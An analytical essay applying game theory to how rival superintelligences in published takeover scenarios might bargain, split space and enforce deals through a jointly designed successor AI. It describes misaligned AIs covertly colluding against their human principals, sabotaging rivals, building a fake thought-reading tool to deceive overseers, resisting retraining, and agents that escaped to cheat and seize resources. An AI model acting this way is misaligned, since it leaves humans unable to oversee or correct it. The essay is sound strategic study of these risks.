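*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, contains a very different story. A company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which secretly gathers resources and influence. After some months, Sable's main worry is that somebody will build a competing AI.

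Sable, the AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't try to bargain with its competitors. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, it spoils other companies' training runs, creates scandals, turns researchers against their employers and arranges for subtle flaws in chips. It can't reach some military laboratories because their networks aren't connected to the outside world, so it starts to look for ways to weaken human control without wrecking the infrastructure it still needs.

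Sable's story differs from the AI Futures Project's stories mostly in timing. Sable acts while its potential rivals are still being trained. A half-trained model can't make a promise or carry out a threat, and Sable can spoil its training with little effort, so Sable has no one to bargain with and no reason to bargain. The military laboratories are the exception, since Sable can't sabotage whatever they are building. A deal might have made sense there eventually, but Sable moves against the humans who run the laboratories before any such AI is ready.

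Yudkowsky and Soares could have made the Sable scenario even more one-sided. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the book's website, they explain that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and it might have become superintelligent almost at once. Other companies would then have had little time to become a worry.

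Sable doesn't have to bargain with itself either. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's companion document to a video version of the story, quotes a passage that compares Sable to 200,000 brains that share memories rather than 200,000 people talking to each other. The video leaves this out for simplicity.

Real AI agents have since behaved less like a single mind. In a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares) and Sabien (2026) describe groups of agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The agents worked together to cheat on tasks and get resources and internet access, but they also argued, put pressure on one another and chose leaders. It seems AIs from a single company may need some politics to act together. The episode is only weak evidence about how Agent-4 and Deep-1 would deal with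 each other, though, because these agents weren't rivals with armies and incompatible plans for the galaxy.

### A plan in which humans make the deal first

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, America and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction of what governments will do, though it does try to predict what would follow if they took the advice.

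Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). It has to work even if each country assumes the other will cheat whenever it can. The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them into data centres that both can inspect. The team estimates that the governments could account for 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to turn them into an AI that gave it a decisive advantage.

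Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders in this story, so the plan can use rival AIs as watchers. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything that each AI does and alert people to anything suspicious. The example of Agent-4 and Deep-1 suggests that the watchers might prefer to make a deal with the AI they are watching. In case that happens, people also monitor the AIs' written reasoning, and the data centres' connections are so slow that smuggling out a model would take decades. The plan also keeps the AIs at about the level of the best human minds until people learn how to align them. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a true superintelligence.

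If an AI escapes or comes close to escaping, people prepare to trade with it rather than treat it as a complete enemy. AIs bargain with each other again at the very end. Alexander expects that countries, companies or individuals will each give their aligned AIs their own values, and that the AIs will then resolve any conflicts by "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves". The AIs don't betray any government, because by this stage each one is supposed to be working for its principal.

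*AI 2040* also sketches four alternatives to its main plan, but they can't be included in a count of endings. One author said in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post that these shorter stories deliberately stop without a definite outcome.

### How common is the bargaining ending?

Both endings of *AI 2027* and Veld's scenario include a secret deal between rival AIs. These are the AI Futures Project's forecasts of what happens when nobody stops the race. The three deals aren't independent, because the same people worked on all of them and Consensus-1 enforces each one. In the group's *AI 2040*, the AIs bargain openly after humans have settled the main questions. The Sable story, the only one here from outside the group, has no secret deal.

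In all three, China also steals an American model, without which its AI would be much further behind. Sable, by contrast, never faces an equal. In two of the three, the weaker side can do serious damage or has nearly caught up, and the stronger side makes concessions to keep the peace. The race ending of *AI 2027* fits this pattern less well, since DeepCent-2 gets a deal despite being far weaker than Agent-5.

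## When would two superintelligences prefer a deal to a fight, and how would they split the gains?

Even a side that expects to win a fight has some reason to make a deal, because even the winner loses something by fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states ever fight. If war always wastes lives and money, there should be a settlement beforehand that both sides would prefer.

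His answer assumes that each state is rational and acts like a single person. Governments often fall short of that, but two superintelligences might come closer, so the model may fit them better than it fits states.

### Fearon's bargaining model

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.7, the winner takes everything, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. On average, A gets 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting and B gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. These are their disagreement points. Both sides prefer a deal to war if it gives A more than 0.6 and leaves B more than 0.2, which means A's share must be between 0.6 and 0.8.

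If A wins with probability p, and A would lose c and B would lose d by fighting, the bargaining range for A's share runs from p − c to p + d. Its width is c + d, their combined loss from war. Making A stronger moves the range upwards, so B gets less, but a deal remains possible. If A would win 99% of the time and d is 0.1, B would rather surrender than fight for a 1% chance of winning. B might still get a small share, but only because A would rather give up a little than fight. DeepCent-2 is in roughly B's position in the race ending.

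In this model, the gains from a deal depend on how much each side would lose in a war, as a fraction of the prize. Two superintelligences could do enormous damage to each other, but the prize is galaxies, and an AI that values space in proportion to its size might regard a ruined planet as a small loss. If each side would lose the equivalent of a thousandth of the prize, A would accept a share of 0.7 but not 0.699, and the two would have almost nothing to gain from talking.

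The two sides have more to bargain over when a war might destroy them both. In Gatlen's example, half of all fights between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 destroy both AIs, and both would prefer a deal to a fight if Agent-5 got between 40% and 90% of space. So *AI 2027*'s explanation for the race deal, that the AIs wish to avoid fighting each other, works only if a fight would probably ruin the winner too, or if the AIs dislike risk.

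### Why rational parties still fight

Fearon gives three reasons why two sides might fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to fighting: private information, commitment problems and stakes they can't divide.

Private information can prevent a deal because each side knows things about its own strength that it can't safely share. Suppose B has a secret weapon and puts its chance of winning at 0.55, while A still puts it at 0.3. A won't take less than 0.6 of the prize, and B won't take less than 0.45. These shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no split satisfies both.

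B would gain from claiming to have the weapon whether or not it did, so A has no reason to believe the claim without proof, and proof might show A how to defend itself. Fearon thinks something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise, but it couldn't explain to the Russians how it planned to beat them without spoiling the plan.

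Superintelligence would remove some sources of disagreement, such as national pride and poor analysis. Two fully rational parties should arrive at the same odds if they have the same information, but rival AIs won't. In Veld's 2026 scenario, Agent-4 has hidden copies of itself, secret ways into military software and a stock of viruses, all of which are worth more while nobody knows where they are. Yet the story gives only one estimate of the odds, and nobody disputes it.

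*AI 2027* assumes even more openness. DeepCent-2 begins by admitting how little it cares about China. A human negotiator would claim to treasure China and demand a lot in exchange for it. Perhaps each AI can tell when the other is lying. If so, the speed of their deal depends heavily on that ability.

Commitment problems can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. Fearon compares one such problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but who each do best by shooting the other in the back. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.85 if it attacks first and 0.6 if B does, with the same costs as before. A will attack if it has less than 0.75 of the prize, and B will attack if A has more than 0.7, so no split keeps both of them peaceful, although both would be better off if neither could attack.

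A fight can also start when one side is growing stronger. The other side may attack early, even if it expects no later attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept once it is weaker. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that this happens when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by staying at peace.

Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the prize and that both sides are patient. B has a 30% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the prize to B. If A's chance is about to rise from 70% to 96%, A will soon be able to insist on 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.768, leaving B 0.232. B therefore does slightly better by fighting now. A would willingly promise to keep to the old terms, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise. With these costs, any rise of more than 25 percentage points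 leads to war.

In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are in B's position because they expect Elara-3 to leave them behind. A rising power can sometimes avoid a war by giving up whatever is making it stronger, and Fearon interprets some European territorial bargains this way. The treaty in Veld's scenario works in much the same way, by switching off most of the world's AI computing power.

Sources of power are also hard to divide. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Space poses the same problem on a far larger scale, because whoever holds half of it can eventually build more weapons than whoever holds a quarter. A split that reflects the current balance of power may therefore change that balance later.

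The basic model counts what war destroys but leaves out the resources each side uses in peacetime to guard against the other. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight once if the alternative is to stay armed forever. If A and B each used more than 0.1 of the prize to guard against the other, peace would waste more than the war in the first example. An AI that plans for millions of years would have to take this into account.

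The third reason is that some prizes, such as the throne of Spain, don't divide well. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because states can usually pay each other, trade one issue against another or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. Powell goes further and argues that this is another commitment problem. A lottery that gives A a 70% chance of the prize and B a 30% chance is always better for both than a war with the same odds, because it destroys nothing, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

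The scenarios mostly assume away private information and indivisible stakes. Space is easy to divide by percentage, and Earth poses no problem because the misaligned AIs don't want it, though they might have. Percentages would also be less useful to an AI that wanted, for example, to stop anyone anywhere from ever building a certain kind of mind, because it would care what happened even in the parts of space it didn't own. The scenarios directly address only one obstacle, commitment, by having the AIs design Consensus-1, but it comes too late for the 2028 alliance in the race ending.

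Getting rid of secrets wouldn't guarantee peace. Before the Second World War, as Powell recounts, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and kept making concessions in the hope of satisfying him. It went to war after learning enough about him to conclude that he wanted more than it was willing to give. Two AIs that could read each other perfectly might likewise discover that neither could trust any deal.

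### Choosing a split

A and B now know that A should get between 60% and 80%. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, with each side's gain measured from its disagreement point. If A's share is x, A gains x − 0.6 and B gains 0.8 − x. The product (x − 0.6)(0.8 − x) is largest at x = 0.7, where each side gains 0.1.

Multiplying the gains may look arbitrary, but Nash proved that no other rule meets four conditions:

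- It wastes nothing, so no other deal would be better for both.
- It treats the two sides alike if their situations are alike.
- It gives the same answer whatever units each side uses to measure its own satisfaction.
- If some deals become impossible, and the chosen deal isn't among them, the choice stays the same.

The last condition is the most disputed. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with the condition that, roughly, a side should never end up worse off because better deals have become available to it. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. In the example, each side could gain at most 0.2, so each gets half of that, and A again ends up with 70%.

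The two rules give different splits if we add a restriction. Suppose A's voters would reject any deal that gave B more than 30% of the prize. Nash's rule still gives A 70%, because the voters have ruled out only deals that the rule doesn't select. But B can now gain at most 0.1, while A can still gain up to 0.2. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule therefore gives A twice as much of the gain as B, and A ends up with about 73%.

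A and B could split the prize in many other ways. For example, they could divide it in proportion to their prospects in a war, which are 0.6 and 0.2, or one side could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

| Rule | A's share |
|---|---|
| B makes a final offer | Just over 60% |
| Nash | 70% |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 70% |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky, if B can get at most 30% | About 73% |
| In proportion to each side's prospects in a war | 75% |
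| A makes a final offer | Just under 80% |

Gatlen's lottery follows the proportional rule, which gives Agent-5 80%. Nash's rule would give it 65%, which is the 40% it could expect from a fight plus half of the 50% that a fight would waste. The choice of rule therefore determines who gets 15% of the universe.

So a calculation like the one *AI 2027* mentions can't settle the split by itself. Superintelligences could do the sums, but they would first have to agree on a rule for dividing the gains, and the stronger side has good reason to favour a rule that suits it. They could disagree about the rule for as long as two people could disagree about the shares. Perhaps all sufficiently intelligent bargainers would settle on the same rule, but nobody has proved this.

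A side that is more averse to risk than its opponent can also expect a smaller share. Suppose that B values a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the prize is worth half as much to it as the whole. The odds stay the same, as do the costs measured in this new value. B would now accept as little as 4% to avoid the gamble of war. Nash's rule gives it about 19% instead of 30%, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives it about 20%.

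### Was a quarter of space enough for Elara-3?

Veld's deal is the only one of the AI Futures Project's secret deals that gives exact shares, so it is the only one we can test with arithmetic. Agent-4 and Deep-2 together get 75% of space, even though they give themselves only a 10% chance of taking over the world.

Suppose first that Elara-3 values space in proportion to its size, and that if it refuses the deal it has a 90% chance of winning everything and a 10% chance of getting nothing. Refusing is then worth 0.9 of the value of all space, minus whatever Elara-3 would lose from the conflict itself. The deal's 0.25 is at least as good only if that loss is at least 0.65.

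Even then, Elara-3 would only just break even. Nash's rule requires both sides to gain equally from the deal. If fighting costs the other two AIs nothing beyond the risk of defeat, the deal meets that rule only when war's cost to Elara-3 is 1.3. At that cost, Elara-3 would rather give up all of space than fight with a 90% chance of winning.

Elara-3 might instead strongly dislike risk. Suppose it values a share x of space at x^a, where a = 1 means that it values space in proportion to the amount it gets, and a smaller a means that it cares more about having some than about having a lot. If the conflict causes no other losses, Elara-3 should accept a quarter only if 0.25^a is at least 0.9, which requires a to be about 0.076 or less. An AI like this would consider 1% of space about 70% as good as all of it, and doubling its share would increase the value by only about 5%.

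Veld's own explanation combines the two, since Elara-3 hates the destruction a war would bring and dislikes risk. Both motives help explain the 25%, but they have to be very strong to justify it.

They are more convincing if we count Earth separately, since the deal leaves Earth alone and a lost war wouldn't. Suppose people value Earth and everyone on it at E times the value of all space. The deal is worth E + 0.25. If Elara-3 could win without killing anyone, a war would be worth 0.9 × (E + 1), so the deal is better whenever E is more than 6.5. If even a victory would destroy half of what people value on Earth, the deal is better whenever E is more than about 1.2.

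Many people would surely say that Earth matters to them more than six times as much as galaxies they will never see. Giving up a quarter of space in exchange for safety looks reasonable for an AI that represents them, but it would look terrible to an AI that, like Safer-4, wants to fill the universe with colonies. So the split depends heavily on whether Elara-3 acts on what Americans want now or on what it expects them to want later.

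These sums simplify the story. The 10% is the misaligned AIs' estimate from before America's restraint towards Iran spoiled their hopes of a larger war, so their chance in December may have been lower. Veld doesn't give Elara-3's estimate. The remaining 90% presumably includes some wars that leave little for anyone, which would make the deal more attractive. The sums also treat Agent-4 and Deep-2 as a single side and assume that space is worth the same no matter when a side gets it.

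Treating Deep-2 and Agent-4 as one side overlooks an option for Elara-3, which could keep 45% of space and offer Deep-2 the other 55% to abandon Agent-4. Elara-3 and Deep-2 would both do better than in the deal they made. Agent-4 would still have its viruses, so it might be too dangerous to leave out, and it could try to outbid Elara-3 for Deep-2's loyalty. With three parties, any split may be vulnerable to a better offer to one of them. Veld's story doesn't mention any such offers, which is surprising when the three superintelligences have so much at stake.

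### Sharing before anyone knows who will win

By the time Elara-3 bargains, one side is already a strong favourite. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for agreeing much sooner. An early deal works like insurance. Two neighbours can agree to share the cost of a house fire only while neither house is burning.

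In the example, America and China each have an even chance of gaining an overwhelming advantage over the other. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser will control 1. Each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is therefore worth only as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000.

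A country with a chance p of winning would accept a guaranteed amount of 10^(4p) instead of the gamble. As the odds become more lopsided, the favourite demands more and there is less to gain from a deal.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Smallest share it would accept | Left over after both sides get their minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% |

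Waiting reduces the gain from a deal on average, even though nobody can predict which way the odds will move. Suppose the favourite's chance is 90% today and is equally likely to be 85% or 95% tomorrow. At 85%, about 75% of the resources would be left over, and at 95%, about 37%. The average is 56%, less than today's 60%. The favourite may still want to wait, because its position relative to the other side tends to improve, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to settle now.

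A strong dislike of risk also makes deals much less vulnerable to overconfidence. If America and China each believed they had a 90% chance of winning, each would still accept a 40% share, so both would prefer an equal split to a fight. In the first example, where A and B valued the prize in proportion to its size, a far smaller disagreement prevented any deal.

The same formula offers another check on Veld's split. With a 90% chance of winning, Elara-3 should insist on about 40% if winning brings 10,000 times as much as losing, so 25% is too little. If winning brought a little over a million times as much, Elara-3 would accept 25%. The universe is far more than a million times the size of anything a loser might keep, so an AI with these values would accept even less, and on this view Elara-3 did rather well to get 25%.

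Forethought also favours early deals because, whatever either side's interests, a single winner might impose its own mistaken values on everyone. If two powers share the future instead, people can compare two ways of living and perhaps trade between them.

The argument is much stronger for governments than for AIs such as Agent-4, which Veld describes as willing to gamble for galaxies. An AI that values space in proportion to how much it gets would find a guaranteed half and an even chance of everything equally good. It would therefore share early only to avoid losses from a fight, or because a more cautious partner offered it something extra. So the best time for such a deal is probably while humans are still in charge of the bargaining.

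OpenBrain's leaders overlook this in the race ending of *AI 2027*, when they see no reason to accept China's offer while America is winning. America might still lose, and China would probably have conceded a great deal to settle. Both countries eventually lose to the AIs, an outcome neither had included in its odds.

The main difficulty with early deals is getting both sides to keep them. Once one side is confident it can take everything, sanctions and a bad reputation won't deter it. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in step, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win by cheating, or could hand some decisions to AI systems that will retaliate against any breach. They could also begin with a deal that expires. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for instance, allowed for a review after 30 years. But if both sides know they will have to renegotiate, they may spend the years before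 then racing for a stronger position. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mix of these methods would work, but accepts that leaders might find them too strange to rely on.

People might also give away too much before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the country's wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became very rich. People who own a future claim on a galaxy might make the same mistake. For deals between individuals, Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can sign away, perhaps to 10% of what they will eventually own, and allowing people to cancel deals that were clearly foolish at the time. A 10% limit would prevent two great powers from agreeing to share the future equally, because each would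 have to promise about half of whatever it might win.

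## Could a jointly designed successor enforce the deal?

Two rival superintelligences have no court to enforce a deal between them, so in both endings of *AI 2027* they build something like one. Veld, in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, compares this to people accepting a government stronger than any of them so that their neighbours can't steal from them. Consensus-1, the jointly designed successor, therefore has to be stronger than either AI by the time one of them wants to cheat. Both AIs also have to be confident that it will stick to the terms before they hand over power.

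### From a rulebook to a treaty

OpenBrain trains its models to follow a document of goals and rules called the Spec. An appendix to *AI 2027* argues that a treaty is a similar document, so anyone who can make a superintelligence follow the Spec can also make one follow a treaty, or a compromise between two sets of goals. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that nobody can do this today, but they expect it to be easy once somebody has solved alignment for superintelligence.

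In the race ending, Agent-4 has more or less solved alignment by November 2027. It understands its own workings well enough to rewrite much of itself as readable (though very long and obscure) code, and it can give its successor the goal it wants. Gatlen guesses that Agent-4 has only a 7% chance of solving alignment well enough in the month the story allows. But the two AIs don't replace themselves with Consensus-1 until 2029, so they have another year or more to work on the problem.

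Building an AI to follow a treaty is harder in one respect than building one to follow a Spec. A company wants its AI to follow the Spec it wrote, but each of two rivals would be glad if their jointly designed AI secretly favoured its own side, so each has to check the other's work as well as its own.

In the second half of the argument, Consensus-1 takes over gradually, as each side replaces its chips with new ones that run only AIs bound by the treaty. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its adversary's. Neither side needs to trust the other's intentions. They also don't need to find every old chip, because once most of a country's infrastructure runs on the new chips, the AIs on them will help find any secret data centres.

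### How many chips are enough?

A simple model can test the 30% example. Suppose that strength in a war is proportional to the number of chips, that America has *a* times as many chips as China, and that each country has replaced a fraction *f* of its chips. Consensus-1 runs on the new chips and fights whichever side breaks the deal.

If America breaks it, America's old chips have a strength of a(1 − f). They face the new chips in America, with a strength of af, and everything in China, with a strength of 1. America loses if

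a(1 − f) < af + 1, which means f > (a − 1)/(2a).

If the two countries start with the same number of chips, America can't win by cheating at any stage. If America has twice as many, the threshold is 25%. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival, so the threshold is 40%.

| Share of chips replaced | America's old chips | Forces against them |
|---|---|---|
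| 0% | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 |

With a fivefold lead, 30% isn't enough. In the story, the new chips are a "significant minority" of the total by October 2028, which could put America above or below the threshold.

This is less damaging than it looks. America could also have won at the start, when its advantage was 5 to 1, but it preferred a deal because even a victory would have done it too much harm. Its prospects get worse as the replacement goes on, so if it didn't attack at 5 to 1, it has less reason to attack at 3.5 to 2.5. The danger is that something else changes during the replacement. If Safer-4 found a way to disable China's nuclear weapons when the two countries had replaced a tenth of their chips, America would still have a 3 to 1 advantage and much less to fear.

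The model also suggests that America could shorten the dangerous period by converting its own chips first. In *AI 2027*, the two countries instead upgrade their data centres in step. China's progress in converting its chips makes no difference to the result, because any AI running on them would oppose an American betrayal, and China is too weak to win by cheating at any stage. Working in step makes more sense if America suspects that Consensus-1 might turn out to favour China.

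The biggest assumption is that Consensus-1 could use its new chips in a fight. The ones in America sit in American buildings and use American electricity. If America could cut the power to all of them at the moment it attacked, it would be using its old chips against only China's, and it would win at any time before it had replaced 80% of its chips. Consensus-1 therefore needs control of its own power supply and guards, and preferably some weapons, well before it has most of the chips. AI 2027 eventually gives it a "supermajority" of chips on both sides, which would probably be enough, but this takes several months.

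*AI 2027* notes in a footnote, as a partial answer, that the two sides can replace the most important chips first. If a tenth of America's chips control its drones and robot factories, and those account for 40% of its strength, replacing that tenth would be enough. But America knows better than China which of its chips matter most, and it has a reason to point to the wrong ones.

### Waiting for the new chips

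In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, governments switch off about 90% of AI computing power during the wait and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. This is far more expensive than choosing the right chips to replace first, but it deals with more of the problem because it also keeps Elara-3 from becoming superintelligent before Consensus-1 is ready.

The shutdown reduces the number of new chips Consensus-1 needs to offset America's lead over China, though the scenario doesn't mention this. Suppose America again has five times as many chips as China, and both countries switch off 90% of them. The remaining Chinese chips, plus new chips equal to just 8% of America's original stock, would then match the remaining American chips. Consensus-1 could have that many new chips within weeks or months of the first deliveries, provided that inspectors could stop anyone from switching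 the old chips back on.

Before the shutdown, companies were using only 13% of AI computing power to serve customers, so the remaining tenth covers much of that demand. Later the countries fit their large data centres with tamper-resistant "server verifiers", which let auditors confirm that nobody is training a new model. The countries can then restore the fast connections.

Hidden chips are a bigger worry while most of the declared ones are off. Intelligence agencies hope to keep hidden chips below 5% of the world's total, but even 5% would provide half as much computing power as the declared data centres are running, and the hidden chips, unlike the declared ones, could train new models. An appendix to *AI 2027* argues more generally that a few secret data centres may do little harm at first, but that in the long run a shutdown favours whichever side is better at smuggling. If the large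 monitored data centres keep working, a small secret one can't keep up with them.

### Trade or merge?

The idea of two AIs replacing themselves with one is much older than *AI 2027*. Wei Dai (2008) compared AIs to companies in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to keep watching the new company's managers, who have interests of their own.

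Two AIs could build a third AI whose goal was a weighted average of theirs, then give it everything they had. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI was running. Any society of AIs might therefore end up merging into one.

Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can rewrite their own goals. They could all adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to confirm that everyone had done it. The process might stall when only two groups remained, because no third party would be left. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 are in roughly that position, which is a good reason for them to build a new AI together instead of promising to rewrite their own goals.

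Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 still have to decide who hands over power first. If Agent-5 gives its data centres to Consensus-1 and DeepCent-2 then keeps its own, Agent-5 may end up much worse off. Dai and others worked on this problem in later forum discussions. One answer is to build the successor so that it serves Agent-5 alone if DeepCent-2 fails to hand over its resources, and DeepCent-2 alone if Agent-5 fails to. It carries out the compromise only once both have handed over their resources. Neither side then loses anything by going first, as long as the successor can tell whether the other has handed over everything.

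Several sceptics in those discussions were unconvinced by that last condition. A human who breaks a contract has a body and an address, while an AI can copy itself to computers anywhere in the world. One participant with some business experience said that almost every deal involves cheating, and that the cheating is new every time. Two AIs could write protections against every trick they had thought of and still be cheated in a way they hadn't foreseen. Supporters replied that a superintelligence could devise a much more secure procedure than people can, which may be true, but it could also devise better ways to cheat.

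### What would a merged AI do with the universe?

A weighted average of goals can produce a very unequal result, even if nobody cheats. Suppose Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 each value space in proportion to how much of it they get, and they agree to weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Each galaxy that Consensus-1 uses for Agent-5's projects then counts four times as much as one used for DeepCent-2's. Consensus-1 therefore maximises the total by using every galaxy for Agent-5's projects, which leaves DeepCent-2 with nothing.

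DeepCent-2 does better if each extra galaxy is worth less than the one before. If both AIs value a share of space at its square root, the same weights give DeepCent-2 about 6% of space. If they value space logarithmically, so that every doubling is worth the same, it gets 20%. So neither AI can work out its share from the weights alone.

A participant in the forum discussions raised the related problem that one AI's goals might turn out to be much easier to achieve than the other's, in which case the merged AI would neglect the harder ones. The AIs might not know in advance whose goals would be harder, so they couldn't correct for this by adjusting the weight given to each AI's goals.

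The simplest remedy is to write each AI's share of space into the agreement. Consensus-1 would then give 20% of space to DeepCent-2's projects, regardless of what it could have achieved there for Agent-5. Something similar happens in the slowdown ending, where Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 agree on property rights in space. In the race ending, Consensus-1 inherits the values of both Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, so DeepCent-2 would need to check very carefully how those values are combined.

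*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post by Dai, describes another obstacle. Some AI safety researchers want to build AIs that let people shut them down or change how they work. Such an AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't allow this, because people could change the merged AI after the deal. The slowdown ending avoids this problem by making Consensus-1 put the treaty above any later order or retraining. America therefore gives up the power to correct the AI that enforces its most important agreement, even if Safer-4 has misjudged what Americans will want in a century.

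### Can the weaker AI check the stronger one's work?

Dai's argument requires both AIs to understand the successor they are building. Gatlen doubts that DeepCent-2 could, given how far ahead Agent-5 is, and compares the problem to the market for used cars. A buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only a low price for either. Similarly, DeepCent-2 would demand a larger share to make up for the risk of being tricked, and Agent-5 might refuse.

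Given Gatlen's odds for a fight, a deal could be possible even if DeepCent-2 thought Agent-5 was probably tricking it. In a fight, Agent-5 wins 40% of the time, DeepCent-2 wins 10% of the time, and otherwise neither survives. Suppose that both AIs value space in proportion to how much of it they get. If DeepCent-2 trusted Agent-5 completely, it would accept any share above 10%. If it thought there was an even chance that Agent-5 had rigged Consensus-1 to give it nothing, it would want more than 20%. Agent-5 could offer up to 60% and still do as well as it would by fighting, so a deal is possible as long as DeepCent-2 thinks the chance of a trick is below about 83%.

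The deal survives that much suspicion only because a fight would be so destructive. If Agent-5 would instead win a fight 88% of the time, and both would perish only 2% of the time, Agent-5 would offer at most 12%. A 17% chance of a trick would then be enough to make DeepCent-2 refuse.

DeepCent-2 has good reason to be suspicious. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts to fool the people at OpenBrain. The tool gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that the AI's thoughts are harmless. DeepCent-2 would need a real version to inspect Consensus-1, and Agent-5 is the AI best able to supply one.

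DeepCent-2 could refuse any design that it can't understand for itself. OpenBrain does much the same in the slowdown ending when it builds Safer-1, which is less capable than Agent-4 but easier to read. But Consensus-1 has to police Agent-5 until the replacement is complete, and an enforcer simple enough for DeepCent-2 to check might not be clever enough to catch Agent-5 cheating.

Gatlen's next objection is that an AI's values may be inseparable from the rest of it. A neural network doesn't store its goals in one place, so engineers can't simply cut them out and put them into a new system. Gatlen guesses there is a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy.

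Sceptics of merging had raised the same difficulty on the forums years earlier. The reply was that, instead of writing their goals down as a formula, the AIs might find the parts of each network that evaluate outcomes and train the successor to maximise a weighted average of the two evaluations. If some AIs had goals that were easy to separate, they could merge and would outcompete those that couldn't. This last argument may hold over many generations of AIs, but it doesn't much help two particular AIs that have to make a deal this year.

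Agent-5's goals would be fairly easy to pass on to a successor because Agent-4 designed it around one aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Consensus-1 could inherit that aim without a complete description of Agent-5's mind, though it would still have to work out what Agent-4, with its jumble of drives, would count as safe. *AI 2027* gives no reason to think that DeepCent-2's goals are as simple.

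Gatlen also worries that a long design process might make human overseers suspicious, or give somebody else the chance to build a stronger AI. The first worry seems misplaced, since both governments know about Consensus-1 and want the AIs to design it. The second is more serious in the slowdown ending, where the AIs strike their deal in July 2028 and factories start converting to the new chips in August. That leaves about a month, which is very little time to combine two minds but more reasonable for building an AI that enforces a list of terms, especially for two superintelligences that think much faster than people.

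### Would a lottery be easier?

Gatlen's alternative, the lottery that gives Agent-5 an 80% chance of surviving and DeepCent-2 a 20% chance, would avoid some of these difficulties. The loser would delete itself, so nobody would have to combine two sets of values or decide how to divide a galaxy. The AIs could also easily hold the draw without a referee. Each AI picks a digit from 0 to 9 and sends the other an encrypted copy that it can't change later. They open both copies and add the digits. If the sum ends in 0 or 1, DeepCent-2 survives, and otherwise Agent-5 does. An AI that picks its digit at random can be sure that the other hasn't rigged the result.

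If Agent-5 loses the lottery, it can delete itself and get nothing, or it can fight with a 40% chance of winning. DeepCent-2 would have a 10% chance if it lost the lottery and fought. So whichever AI loses will fight, and since both know this beforehand, there is no point in holding the lottery.

Gatlen recognises that each AI needs a guarantee that the loser will disappear, but that neither can safely give the other the power to delete it, and there is no stronger third party to enforce the deal. The AIs could try to build one, but an enforcer that both trusted could just as well divide space between them, which would suit any AI that dislikes gambling with its existence.

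The lottery's enforcer might still be easier for DeepCent-2 to check than a successor with two sets of values, because it only has to read a number and delete the loser. But the enforcer would have to be powerful enough to delete Agent-5 even if Agent-5 resisted, and DeepCent-2 would have to be sure that it would do so.

### Could anyone make the chips today?

Consensus-1 depends on chips designed to run only the AIs that the treaty allows. Game consoles are already designed to run only software that their makers have approved, but hobbyists have broken into many of them, and a superpower or a superintelligence would try much harder to break into the chips.

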